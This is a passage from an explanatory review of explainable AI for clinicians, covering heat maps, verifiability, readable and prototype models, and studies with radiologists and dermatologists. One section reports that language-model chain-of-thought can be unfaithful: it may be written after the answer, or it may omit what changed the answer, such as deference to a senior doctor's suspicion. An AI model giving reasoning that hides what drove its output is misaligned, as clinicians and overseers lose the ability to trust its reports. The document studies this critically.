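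Their ideal reader notices everything in the image and knows how often each pattern in it goes with disease. A heat map can help a clinician who falls short of this demanding standard in two ways. It may direct her attention to a faint shadow behind the heart that she had missed, or it may expose a fault in the model by showing a bright patch over the scanner mark. Guo and colleagues add that people may find it easier to work from an explanation than to extract the same information from the original data, which matters to a clinician with many films to read in a morning.

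A precedent seems to offer more. Suppose the software shows the clinician a patient from last winter whose film looked much like this one and who turned out to have pneumonia. That outcome is new to her, and it isn't visible on the current patient's film. It can teach her something because no real clinician knows exactly how often such films go with pneumonia. Strictly, the proof covers precedents too, since an ideal reader who knew that frequency would learn nothing from one more example.

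However, the model may have learned from the same patient. If his film and diagnosis were in the training data, they helped set the parameters that produced the flag. Treating his case as independent evidence would then count it twice, a mistake that Amin and colleagues call correlation neglect.

Suppose she would normally let a close match with confirmed pneumonia double the odds. Her estimate would rise from 59% to 74%, but if the flag already reflected everything she could learn from the match, it should stay at 59%. The mistake is harmless here because she would treat the patient at either probability. But when the model's specificity on portable films was only 0.60, the flag was weaker evidence and left the probability at 48%, just below the treatment threshold. Doubling those odds gives 65%, so she would treat a patient she should not have treated on the evidence she had.

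Amin and colleagues use a simplified model to work out when overlap makes an AI system's output harmful. In the model, a doctor and the system each form an opinion by averaging many small clues, and overlap is the share of the system's clues that the doctor already has. If the overlap is below one half, the output helps even a doctor who treats it as wholly independent. Above one half, a weak system makes such a doctor worse off. At 80% overlap, for example, she does better without the output unless it is more than 60% as precise as everything she knew beforehand. Their result is about predictions, but a precedent from the model's own training data, shown beside the model's flag, plausibly has a high overlap too.

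The overlap is unlikely to be complete, because the pneumonia model received only the earlier patient's film and label, while his record may contain his blood results, his history of heart failure and how he responded to antibiotics. These details are the part of the precedent most likely to be new to both the model and the clinician. Showing patients whom the model never trained on would also reduce the overlap. However, if software chooses them by the model's measure of similarity, it may pick films with the same scanner mark.

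Guo and colleagues tried to measure some of these quantities with hospital records and chest radiographs, for a hypothetical decision about whether to perform a biopsy. They compared two methods that score parts of the input by their influence on the prediction, LIME and SHAP, with two that each show a similar case, one with the same label and the other with a different label. On their own, the cases carried more information about the disease than the influence scores. All four carried far less than the patient data itself, and none added much to what the doctors' decisions already reflected. However, the researchers inferred those decisions by applying rules to radiologists' written reports, so they were not real biopsy decisions.

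### Faithful, plausible and verifiable explanations

People who evaluate explanations often measure some other quality and hope that better decisions will follow. Three of these qualities are easy to confuse with informativeness.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output. A complete list of a model's millions of parameters would be perfectly faithful, but no clinician could use it. An explanation can also help without being faithful. One group in the hotel-review experiment saw words highlighted at random, which can't have described the model's reasoning, yet their accuracy was 7 percentage points higher than without highlights. Perhaps the highlights made them read more carefully or take the model more seriously.

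Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to its reader. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes a model that wrongly classifies a film review as favourable and highlights the phrases that influenced it, which praise the special effects and the theme. The highlights look convincing, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. A reader who relied on them would feel more confident in a wrong answer. By contrast, "because of the mark in the corner" is an implausible reason to diagnose pneumonia, yet it was worth 0.10 to the clinician.

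Verifiability is how far an explanation lets its reader check that the prediction is correct. Suppose the model draws a box around a large white patch in the right lung. The clinician can check at a glance that the patch is there. If she had already seen it and accounted for it in her 30% estimate, the box is easy to verify but gives her no new reason to treat the patient.

### Whether explanations help only by allowing verification

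Verifiability arguably matters most in practice. Fok and Weld argue that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the model's answer. They judge success by complementary performance, where a person and a model together do better than either would alone.

Fok and Weld's clearest example is a maze. A model predicts that there is a way through and draws the route. Finding a route takes a long time, but a person can check the drawn one in seconds by tracing it with a finger. If it goes through a wall, she can reject it and search for herself. Such checks can make even a poor model useful. Fok and Weld imagine someone who gets 80% of answers right alone and has a model that is right only 10% of the time, with explanations that always let her tell which answers are correct. She accepts the model's correct answers and solves the other 90% of problems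 herself, getting 82% right overall.

They support the argument with a table of 29 experiments. In five, the explanations allowed people to verify the answer, and in all five the person and model together did better than either alone (complementary performance). These five involved a maze, trivia, questions answerable from Wikipedia and two sets of multiple-choice questions. Of the other 24 experiments, 21 did not produce complementary performance. The remaining three did, but they also did when people saw only the model's answer and its confidence, so the explanations may have contributed nothing. The only experiment on a clinical decision, the treatment of sepsis, was among the 21.

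The table doesn't show how much of this pattern is due to the explanations and how much to the tasks. Mazes and trivia questions have definite answers that people can recognise when shown them. But no one can be sure whether a patient will develop sepsis or a defendant will reoffend, even with all the available evidence. Fok and Weld accept that most tasks don't allow easy verification with any method of explanation, which suggests that better explanations alone would not turn the failures into successes.

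Complementary performance is also a stricter test than informativeness. Fok and Weld's table lists the hotel-review experiment as a failure, although Guo and colleagues found that its explanations improved people's accuracy by up to 10 points. Both assessments are fair because the model was much more accurate than the people, and the explanations narrowed that gap without making people more accurate than the model. Fok and Weld suspect that people in such experiments simply learn to trust the model more, in which case the model might as well have decided alone. A hospital that requires a clinician to make the decision would still count the improvement as a benefit.

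Guo and colleagues reject the claim itself because, in their view, it overlooks explanations that give little information about the right answer but help people use what they know. A model's error rate can help in this way. The low specificity on portable films was enough to change the clinician's decision, although it could not show whether any single flag was correct. The scanner-mark explanation also does not settle whether a patient has pneumonia, since 30% of the patients it applies to have it.

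Fok and Weld anticipate part of this objection. They accept that an explanation may reveal a fatal flaw, and mention a lung-cancer model whose explanation highlights an artefact outside the lung on a CT scan. They think such cases rarely help, for two reasons. A model often makes mistakes for believable reasons, as in the film review. It can also be right for the wrong reason, so that a person who spots the flaw rejects a correct answer or has to solve the problem from scratch. The clinician meets the second problem when she leaves the 75 patients with pneumonia untreated. In the invented case, rejecting the flawed flags is still worthwhile because 175 other patients benefit. If more than half of the patients with flawed flags had pneumonia, she would do better to treat them all.

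The claim is therefore too strong as a general rule, but a weaker version is convincing. The easier it is to check an answer with an explanation's help, the more likely the explanation is to improve decisions. Fok and Weld themselves treat verification as a matter of degree. A line through 90% of the maze would probably be enough to check the answer, since it leaves little to solve.

Partial checking is the most a clinician can expect with pneumonia, which has no definitive test. Checking may also support a prediction of pneumonia without being able to refute one. Clear lung inside the model's box doesn't prove that the rest of the lung is healthy, just as a route that goes through a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no exit. In another of their mazes, the task is to find the nearest of three exits. They predict, without having tested it, that drawing the route to one exit would not help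 much, but that drawing the shortest route to each would. A clinician hesitating between pneumonia and heart failure has a similar problem, because reasons for pneumonia alone don't let her compare the two.

### Measuring the information that people have not used

If an explanation is worth only what it adds to a reader's own knowledge, developers need to find out what readers already use. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proposed inferring this from people's decisions, and *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) developed and tested the method. Any information that people use should affect their decisions. The researchers therefore estimate how well an ideal reader could do if she saw only those decisions, and how much better she could do if she also saw an extra piece of information.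 That improvement is the value of the information that people have left unused.

In their experiment, 421 people guessed the prices of 12 houses each, then revised their guesses after seeing a model's prediction. The researchers disguised two of the six facts about each house as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" so that people could make little sense of them. One model used all six facts and the other used only the four undisguised ones. The researchers added noise to the first model's data to make the two models about equally accurate, but the first model's predictions could still add more to people's guesses.

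Some participants also saw SHAP scores, which show how much each fact raised or lowered the predicted price. Others saw the same scores with highlights on the facts that contributed most to what the prediction added to human judgment. With the six-fact model, people's average error fell by 6.0 percentage points with no explanation, 5.9 with ordinary SHAP scores and 6.9 with the highlights. But the highlights didn't always help. With the model that had less to add, error fell by 5.3 points for people who saw them, less than that model's average of 6.0 across all three conditions.

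A gain of one percentage point is modest, given that the researchers designed the experiment to leave people something to learn. They also needed a separate set of unaided human guesses to work out what to highlight, and a hospital would have to collect something similar from its own clinicians. *ComplLLM* (2026) applies the same idea to text by training language models to point out useful signals that decision-makers have not used.

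The method can also measure how much of the available information people fail to use. Guo, Wu and colleagues applied it to an existing study in which more than 5,000 people tried to tell real videos from deepfakes, convincing fakes made with AI. The model's predictions contained about 65% of the information available for the task, and people's unaided judgments contained about 15%. After people saw the predictions, their judgments contained about 30%, less than half of what they would have had by copying the model.

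The researchers compared five models with radiologists' written reports on chest radiographs, using blood tests for heart damage and heart strain as the correct answer. The models' outputs and the reports each contained information that the other lacked. Combining them could therefore improve on either, at least for an ideal reader, but no radiologist here saw a model's output before writing a report.

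## Showing how the model reached its output

The most direct way to tell a clinician what a flag is based on is to show her how the model produced it. This gives her a reason to believe the flag only if the process was sound, and she can judge that only if she can follow the process.

### Three levels of transparency

Lipton divides transparency into three levels. The most demanding is simulatability, which means that a person could use the patient's data and the model's parameters to work through every calculation in a reasonable time. He concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but people can do so little arithmetic that plausible limits differ by only a few orders of magnitude. At one calculation a second, a million multiplications would take eleven and a half days without a break, and models for reading radiographs generally need many more. Decision trees are harder to classify. They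 sort patients by yes-or-no questions, and even a tree with thousands of branches may need only a dozen questions for any one patient. A clinician could then follow the prediction for her patient without understanding the whole tree.

Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning someone can put into words. For example, one branch of a decision tree might contain all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, will settle on a single solution, but they have no such proof for deep neural networks, the many-layered models used to read most medical images.

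Linear models reliably have only algorithmic transparency, despite their reputation for being interpretable. A linear model with 10,000 inputs is not simulatable. It is also not decomposable if each input is, for example, a weighted mixture of forty blood tests, and linear models often need such heavily processed inputs to perform as well as deep networks. Lipton concludes that a compact neural network could be more transparent than a very large linear model or an unwieldy list of rules.

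Even a weight with an obvious meaning can mislead. In Lipton's example, the weight for vaccination in a model of flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age or frailty. Suppose vaccination halves the risk, from 10% to 5% in old people and from 2% to 1% in young people, and that 80% of the old and 20% of the young are vaccinated. In a town with 1,000 old and 1,000 young people, 42 of the 1,000 vaccinated people catch flu, compared with 36 of the 1,000 unvaccinated. A model without age as an input would give vaccination a positive weight, as if it raised the risk, but adding age would make the weight negative.

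How developers built and tested a model is also hard to convey. *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (Hussain, 2024) showed physicians a model's predictions alongside results from a simulated drug trial, for 12 invented patients with multiple myeloma, a bone marrow cancer. The physicians rated the model as more reliable after viewing information about its quality, but most could not describe the validation procedures they had just reviewed.

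### A model simple enough to read

Rich Caruana and colleagues' 2015 model, which rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die, was designed for people to read. It adds up contributions from each fact about the patient and from some pairs of facts, which is equivalent to multiplying the odds of death by a factor for each one.

Suppose a simpler model of this type gives every pneumonia patient starting odds of death of 0.02. It multiplies the odds by 3 for patients over 75, by 2 for those breathing very fast and by 0.6 for those with asthma. For a 78-year-old with asthma who is breathing very fast, the odds are 0.02 × 3 × 2 × 0.6 = 0.072, a probability of about 7%. Without asthma, the odds would be 0.12, a probability of about 11%.

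A doctor who read the factor of 0.6 would probably be surprised, because asthma ought to make pneumonia more dangerous. If she knew that hospitals treat pneumonia patients who have asthma more aggressively, she could work out where the factor came from. Reading the model before a hospital uses it can therefore expose a problem that doesn't show up in its accuracy on test cases. A developer could then delete the factor, but that might not be enough, because if the model also had a factor for inhaler use, some of the same effect would remain there.

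The factor of 0.6 accurately describes how the model reached 7%, and it is a fair reason to believe that figure for a patient who will get the usual intensive treatment. But it is not a reason to put him at the back of the queue. For a readable model to justify a decision, someone has to check that its associations would still hold if doctors acted on its predictions. The check can't be done from the model alone because, as Lipton points out, the associations a supervised model learns need not be causal.

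Reading a model also works best when the reader already has firm expectations. Most doctors would question a model that treated asthma as protective, but an equally misleading effect for an obscure blood test might not seem odd to anyone.

### Feature scores and heat maps

A clinician can't read the radiograph model in this way, because its inputs are pixels and it has millions of parameters. Developers instead estimate how much each part of the input affected the output. One method, LIME, makes many slightly altered versions of a patient's data, records the model's output for each, and fits a small linear model to those outputs. The small model's weights are the feature scores, and they apply only to cases very close to that patient's. A common kind of heat map is made similarly, by calculating how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly, then colouring the pixels with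 the most influence.

Developers can test whether a heat map is faithful by replacing the pixels it marks as important with random ones and measuring how much the model's output changes. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) did this in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, for a model that distinguishes melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from nevi, which are harmless moles. Suppose someone ran the same test on the breathless patient's film, which scored 0.82. If scrambling a highlighted patch of lung lowered the score only to 0.80, but scrambling the scanner mark lowered it to 0.35, the map would be unfaithful, because the score depended far more on the mark than on the lung.

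Even with a faithful map, the clinician has to guess what the model responded to in the highlighted area. Chanda and colleagues call this the interpretability gap. If a map highlights the lower left of a mole and a dermatologist finds a suspicious feature there, she will assume that the model responded to that feature, but it may have responded to a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark in the same area. She will feel that the model has confirmed her suspicion, when she supplied the reason herself. If she finds nothing suspicious there, she won't know what to conclude.

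A heat map would give a clinician a reason to believe a model's pneumonia flag only if it came with a statement of what the model had detected and some evidence that this finding is associated with pneumonia. A map alone can seldom support a flag, though it may discredit one, as when the bright patch lies over a scanner mark.

### Rudin's case for readable models, and the replies

Cynthia Rudin objects to post-hoc explanations of black boxes in high-stakes decisions partly because they leave this guesswork to the user. She wants developers to build models that people can understand directly. Few developers of skin cancer software have done so. Chanda and colleagues cite a 2022 review of 29 studies of explainable AI for dermoscopic images, which are magnified photographs of the skin. Only two used inherently interpretable methods, and the other 27 used post-hoc methods, which are available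 in many software libraries and don't need experts to annotate images.

Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues reply that thorough testing, on both the developers' own data and outside data, can deal with doubts about reliability without the problems that explanations introduce. This is close to London's position on aspirin, and has the same weakness when a clinician needs to judge a single flag. A different reason to keep post-hoc methods, according to Lipton, is that they let people interpret an opaque model without sacrificing its predictive performance. Rudin, however, denies that readable models usually predict less well.

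Chanda and colleagues tried to build a model that satisfied both sides. Fourteen dermatologists annotated 3,611 images of melanomas and nevi. They were told each diagnosis, chose the visible characteristics that explained it, such as "grey patterns", from a fixed list, and outlined them on the image. The model learned to detect these characteristics, and the software diagnosed melanoma whenever it detected at least two melanoma characteristics. That last step is easy to follow. How the model gets from pixels to characteristics is still opaque, but a dermatologist can look inside the outline and judge whether the grey pattern is there.

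The model's balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 81%, compared with 80% for an ordinary network trained on diagnoses alone. Chanda and colleagues say this refutes the idea of a trade-off between performance and interpretability. The result is encouraging, but the test set had only 200 lesions and the margin of error was about five points either way, so a modest loss of accuracy could have gone unnoticed. The model's most common explanation for a nevus was "melanoma simulator", meaning a harmless mole that looks like a melanoma, because one dermatologist had chosen this label for most of the nevi. Many of the clinicians who later used the system disagreed with this explanation.

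Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, report that the original model did not generalise well enough because it could learn only from annotated images. They gave a second version one output for the diagnosis and another for the characteristics, so that it could also learn diagnoses from unannotated images. Its balanced accuracy was 86.5% on images from the same sources as its training data and 76.9% on images from a clinic it had not trained on, compared with 83.6% and 77.1% for an ordinary network.

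When the model outputs the characteristics and the diagnosis separately, it no longer derives the diagnosis from the characteristics. Both outputs come from the same network, so they are probably related, but the software could display "grey patterns" beside a diagnosis of melanoma that depended on something else. A dermatologist can still check the skin for grey patterns, but she has lost the assurance that the diagnosis would have been different without them, which Rudin wants a readable model to provide. Here the developers improved the model by giving up part of that assurance, although a larger set of annotated images might have made this unnecessary.

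### What explanations did for dermatologists

The 2024 experiment tested the first version on 116 clinicians. They diagnosed images without help, then with the model's diagnoses, and finally with its diagnoses and explanations. The explanations consisted of named characteristics, outlines on the image and the model's confidence. Chanda and colleagues used outlines because the dermatologists they consulted found that coloured heat maps obscured the lesion.

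Clinicians' average balanced accuracy rose from 66.2% without help to 72.3% with the diagnoses. Adding explanations raised it to 73.2%, but chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about a third of the time (P = 0.34). With explanations, 52 clinicians performed better, 34 performed worse and 30 performed the same.

The effect on attitudes was much clearer. With explanations, clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by about 12% and their trust in the model's decisions by about 18%. They also agreed with the model slightly more often, in 79.5% of cases instead of 77.1%. When the model was wrong, they agreed with it in 67.9% of cases instead of 63.0%. That last increase was not statistically significant, but it is not evidence that explanations helped them catch errors.

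The clinicians' trust also did not follow the model's confidence. On a scale from 1 to 10, their average trust score was 6.95 when the software showed high confidence and 6.96 when it showed low confidence. When the clinicians and the model both diagnosed melanoma, trust was somewhat higher if the model's reasons overlapped with those the clinicians had given earlier (a correlation of 0.23). A reason the clinician has already thought of is unlikely to be informative, even though it is natural to trust a colleague who notices the same things.

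In the 2025 study, Chanda and colleagues asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 images each, half of them melanomas, while a webcam or a dedicated device tracked their eyes. Average balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the model's diagnoses alone and 82.7% with explanations as well (P = 0.013). That gain of 2.8 points is a little under half an extra correct diagnosis per 16 images. The gain was significant among the 51 dermatologists in the webcam group but not among the 25 who used the dedicated device, though the second group may have been too small to detect it.

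Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons why the results differed from those of 2024. The newer model was more accurate, and it showed only its highest-confidence explanation, whereas the older one showed every characteristic it detected. The dermatologists also had less to do, because they did not have to rate their trust and confidence after each image.

The order of the sessions may be another reason. All the dermatologists saw the same images twice, at least two weeks apart, and the explanations always came the second time. Chanda and colleagues cite evidence that doctors remember medical images poorly, but that evidence comes from radiology. The dermatologists might also have become used to the task or taken more care in the second session. If half of them had seen the explanations first, the study could have separated these effects from the effect of the explanations.

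Eye tracking showed that dermatologists made more fixations (brief pauses of the eye on one spot) when they disagreed with the model. With diagnoses alone, they averaged 14.2 fixations when they agreed and 19.6 when they disagreed. With explanations, the averages rose to 16.7 and 22.7, as expected, since there was more on the screen to look at. When the model was wrong, however, explanations made no significant difference to how much they looked.

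### Whether written reasoning reflects what drove the answer

A language model, which learns to produce text by training on large amounts of it, can describe a finding and argue from it in ordinary sentences. This seems to supply what a heat map lacks. Developers call a step-by-step answer a chain of thought, and asking for one can improve a model's performance on complex problems. A clinician who reads the steps may reasonably assume that the model used them to reach its answer.

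The order of the text is one reason for doubt. A language model writes a word or part of a word at a time, and each choice depends on what came before, so only steps written before an answer can influence it. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues give an example from their 2026 experiment with radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. A 59-year-old woman who had been blind in one eye for several years had a mass in that eye socket and more masses in her liver. The model's "step-by-step" answer opens by diagnosing a melanoma of the eye that has spread, then lists the evidence. The list may contain good reasons for the diagnosis, but it can't have produced the diagnosis because the model wrote the list afterwards.

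Reasoning that comes before the answer may still leave out what mattered. Suppose a language model is given the breathless patient's notes and diagnoses heart failure. Someone then adds a line saying that a senior doctor suspects pneumonia, and the model changes its answer to pneumonia. If the new reasoning covers the patient's fever and chest sounds but never mentions the senior doctor, it has omitted what changed the answer. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have found explanations to be unfaithful to a model's decision, which makes them of little help in verifying how the model reasoned. Their own material includes correct diagnoses with incorrect explanations.

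People also give misleading explanations for their decisions. Lipton cites college admissions, where officials have attributed decisions to an applicant's "leadership" or "originality", words that often disguised racial or gender discrimination. He warns that developers who optimise explanations to satisfy readers may, deliberately or not, produce plausible but misleading ones.

Like the sentence about the dense area in the lung, unfaithful reasoning can still support a diagnosis if the clinician can confirm its claims about the patient and those claims favour that diagnosis over the alternatives. For instance, the woman's notes record her long blindness, which suggests a disease that began in the eye. When the researchers asked the same model for a list of possible diagnoses, it put a cancer that had spread to the eye from elsewhere at the top and left out melanoma. A doctor could use her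 history of blindness to choose between the two answers without knowing what went on inside the model.

### Three formats for radiologists

Spitzer and colleagues tested whether such text improves diagnosis. They gave 101 American radiologists the same 20 real cases, for a total of 2,020 assessments. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work without support or with one of three kinds of answer from an early 2024 version of GPT-4. The first kind was a short answer that gave one diagnosis with little or no explanation. The second listed five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a brief comment. The third gave step-by-step reasoning for a single diagnosis and was about three times as long as the short answer.

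| Format | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no support | Followed correct diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step by step | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The last two columns give separate ranges for cases where the model's explanation was correct and cases where it was not. Only the step-by-step format produced a significant gain over no support. It also outperformed the short answer by 7.2 points (P = 0.040) and the list by 9.7 points (P = 0.004).

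Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. The table supports this in comparison with the list, whose readers followed most of the wrong diagnoses, but not in comparison with the short answers, since radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about equally often with those and the step-by-step answers. The step-by-step answers seem to have led to higher scores than the short ones mainly because radiologists accepted more of the correct diagnoses. Since GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group, almost anything that made radiologists defer to it more would have raised their scores.

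The radiologists also paid little attention to whether the reasoning was sound. When the model gave step-by-step answers, they followed its correct diagnoses in 90.8% of cases when the explanation was correct and in 94.0% when it was incorrect. If they had been checking the steps and acting on what they found, mistakes in the steps should have made them less likely to follow the diagnosis.

Part of the step-by-step format's advantage may come from better advice, because the model was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out steps and in 75% when it gave short answers. The format stayed ahead after the researchers adjusted statistically for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct. But it no longer had a significant advantage when they kept only the cases in which both were right in every format or wrong in every format. In those cases, the radiologists' accuracy was 94.0%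 with steps, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the short answer. The researchers point out that this comparison drops the cases where support made the most difference. The experiment is good evidence that an answer's format matters, but weaker evidence that radiologists used the reasoning to judge the answer.

Other work on language models gives similar grounds for caution. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. Its suggestions were error-free for one group and contained serious, deliberately inserted errors for the other. About 70% of the physicians consulted it, and those shown the flawed suggestions did significantly worse, despite their training. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda,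 Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports both a benefit and a harm in its title.

### Fact-checking and trust

If written reasoning is useful mainly for the claims it makes, software could check those claims one by one. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering through Atomic Fact Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this. A language model answers a clinical question using passages from medical guidelines. The software splits the answer into single statements, called atomic facts, and the language model marks each one true or false against the guidelines. The clinician can trace each statement to its source, which makes the answer much easier to verify than a long, fluent argument.

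An answer can be wrong for a particular patient even if every statement in it is true. Suppose the software recommends amoxicillin for the breathless patient and cites a guideline that prefers it for mild pneumonia. Each statement could pass the check even if he were allergic to penicillin and the answer didn't mention it. Checking statements against a guideline can reveal contradictions, but not a missing fact about the patient.

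*Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Adams, Marx and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the approach with 356 clinicians, using recommendations for cancer treatment. The clinicians trusted the recommendations more, but that doesn't show whether they also made more correct decisions.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 recommendations are correct and clinicians follow 70% of them, regardless of which are correct. If fact-checking raised this to 85% for correct and wrong recommendations alike, clinicians would follow 120 more correct ones and 30 more wrong ones. If it instead helped them tell the two apart, they might follow 90% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. They would then follow 800 recommendations in total instead of 850, so a trial that measured only average trust could rank the more useful system lower.

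Researchers nevertheless often measure trust. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) analysed 82 studies in which people used explanations from working AI systems. It notes that most evaluations of explanations concentrate on understanding, trust and performance, and that the practical value of explanation methods still needs to be proven. A trial to test whether an explanation helps clinicians decide would have to include both correct and wrong recommendations, and count how often the clinicians followed each.

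## Explaining with prototypes and constructed examples

Doctors often explain a diagnosis by pointing to an example. A radiologist teaching a student may show a textbook film and say that pneumonia at the base of the right lung usually looks like that. She hasn't described how she reads films, but the student can now recognise something that the words "dense area with air-filled airways" only partly convey. Software can also explain a prediction by showing an example, and how much this helps depends on the kind of example.

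### Examples that illustrate and examples that count as evidence

The textbook X-ray makes a rule easier to grasp, and a drawing would work equally well. A precedent has to be a real case. Suppose the radiologist says she once mistook a shadow like this one for old scarring when the patient had pneumonia. If she invented the case, it gives no reason to suspect pneumonia now.

Software can show a typical film of pneumonia with every pneumonia flag, right or wrong, so seeing one should not change the clinician's estimate of how likely pneumonia is, though it might help her read the patient's film. A precedent can change that estimate if the software picked the case for its resemblance to the patient's and would have shown a case without pneumonia had one been a closer match.

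Prototypes, counterfactual examples and worked examples mainly illustrate. A prototype shows what is typical of a class. A counterfactual example is a case altered so that the model would give a different output. A worked example is a case shown with the steps that lead to its answer.

For the breathless patient, a counterfactual might be his own film with the scanner mark erased, which the model would no longer flag. This shows the clinician that the model relied on the mark, but no patient ever had the altered film, so it has no outcome to learn from. Counterfactuals are easy to make when a case consists of a few recorded facts. In the simple risk model for pneumonia deaths, someone only has to change "asthma" to "no asthma". For images, a second program has to draw the altered picture. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*,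 caution that such programs offer only limited guarantees that the result will be plausible and clinically meaningful. If the program removed the pneumonia but also shrank the heart, the clinician couldn't tell which change had affected the model's output.

A worked example might start with a chest X-ray that has a shadow on the right. The shadow hides the edge of the heart, so it is in the middle lobe, which touches the heart there, and a patient with this shadow and a fever probably has pneumonia. A student can repeat those steps on the next X-ray. But steps written by a person may be unrelated to how a model reads the X-ray. A prototype network comes closer to giving a worked example of its own calculation.

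### How a prototype network classifies an image

Most later prototype networks are modelled on ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues introduced in *This Looks Like That* (2018). The colleagues included Cynthia Rudin, who argues for readable models in high-stakes decisions. The team trained ProtoPNet to recognise 200 species of bird, with ten prototypes for each species.

1. An ordinary image-reading network divides the photograph into a grid of 7 × 7 patches and turns each patch into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers.
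2. Each prototype is also an embedding. The program measures its distance from every patch and converts the distances into similarity scores.
3. For each prototype, the program keeps only the best match.
4. It multiplies each of these scores by a weight and adds up the results for each species.
5. It converts the totals into probabilities.

The similarity score in step 2 is:

similarity = log( (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) )

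Here *d* is the distance between the two embeddings, so d² is the sum of the squared differences between their numbers, and ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. A squared distance of 0.16 gives a similarity of about 2.0, and 1.54 gives about 0.5. If ε is 0.0001, a perfect match gives 9.2.

Suppose a small network of this kind reads the breathless patient's film with two prototypes for each class, all with a weight of 1.

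| Prototype | Best match on his film |
|---|---|
| Pneumonia: dense area at the lung base | 2.0 |
| Pneumonia: air-filled airways in a dense area | 1.5 |
| No pneumonia: clear lung base | 1.0 |
| No pneumonia: sharp edge of the diaphragm | 0.5 |

The totals are 3.5 for pneumonia and 1.5 for no pneumonia. The program converts them to probabilities with softmax, which raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each total and divides each result by the sum of both. For pneumonia, that gives 33.1 / (33.1 + 4.5), or about 88%. Like any other score, the 88% is a trustworthy probability only if the model is well calibrated.

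Unlike a heat map, this breakdown lets the clinician adjust the prediction. If she decides that the "dense area" is a fold of skin, she can strike out the 2.0, which makes the totals equal and lowers the probability to 50%.

Step 3 keeps only one match per prototype, so a film with dense areas in both lungs may score no higher than a film with a dense area in one. *This looks like what?*, a survey of 53 papers on such models (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), lists this inability to count as a weakness, along with the failure to capture how the matched parts relate to one another.

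Training has three stages. The first adjusts the network and the prototypes together, drawing patches towards prototypes of their own class and away from those of other classes. The second replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training image of the same class, so that users can see the prototype as part of a real photograph. The third adjusts the weights. A match with another class's prototype initially counts against a class with a weight of −0.5, and this stage pushes those negative weights towards zero. Chen and colleagues wanted the model to rely less on arguments of the form "it is this species because it isn't that one". With the negative weights left in, the film in the example would have scored 95% instead of 88%.

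In a medical version, each prototype would therefore be a piece of a real patient's film with a known label. It would still be a weak precedent, because training selected it for helping to separate the classes, not for coming from the patient most similar to the current one. Its label also helped to produce the flag, so the prototype isn't independent evidence that the flag is correct.

Chen and colleagues stress that the comparisons are part of the calculation, unlike a post-hoc explanation. On cropped bird photographs, using these comparisons lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points relative to ordinary networks of the same design, and it raised accuracy for two of the six designs. The result supports Rudin's view that readable models need not predict much worse. But only the last few steps are readable. The network that turns patches into embeddings is as opaque as any other,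 and it determines which patches count as similar.

### Similarity for a network and for a person

"This looks like that" is an explanation only if the two things look alike to the reader for the same reasons the model matched them. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) tests whether ProtoPNet meets that condition.

In one experiment, researchers altered photographs that the network had classified correctly, changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. In one photograph, the network had matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's head. After the change, it matched the same prototype to the bird's stomach, with an even higher score, and still named the right species. For at least 93% of 200 photographs, the researchers could move one of the five best matches to the wrong place. Training the network to resist such changes reduced how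 often this worked to about 30%, but accuracy fell by around 20 percentage points.

Nobody is likely to doctor a radiograph in this way, so their other experiment matters more for hospitals. They compressed the training photographs of half the species as JPEG files, which leaves traces that people barely see. The networks' accuracy was 80–82% on test photographs compressed in the same pattern. On the uncompressed originals, it was 45–50%, and the similarity scores of the best matches dropped sharply although the pictures looked the same. The networks had learned to use the compression as a clue to the species, but the prototypes on display did not show this.

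This shortcut would be harder to catch than the scanner mark. If the portable machine compressed its files more heavily than the others, the clinician might see one patch of diseased lung matched to another, while the score depended on compression visible in neither picture. Hoffmann and colleagues add that most people can tell a bird's head from its stomach, but a similar error in a medical image could easily go unnoticed. They reduced the fault by compressing training photographs of all species at random, though the scores still varied somewhat with compression. Accuracy on the original photographs stayed within two points of that of networks trained on clean ones.

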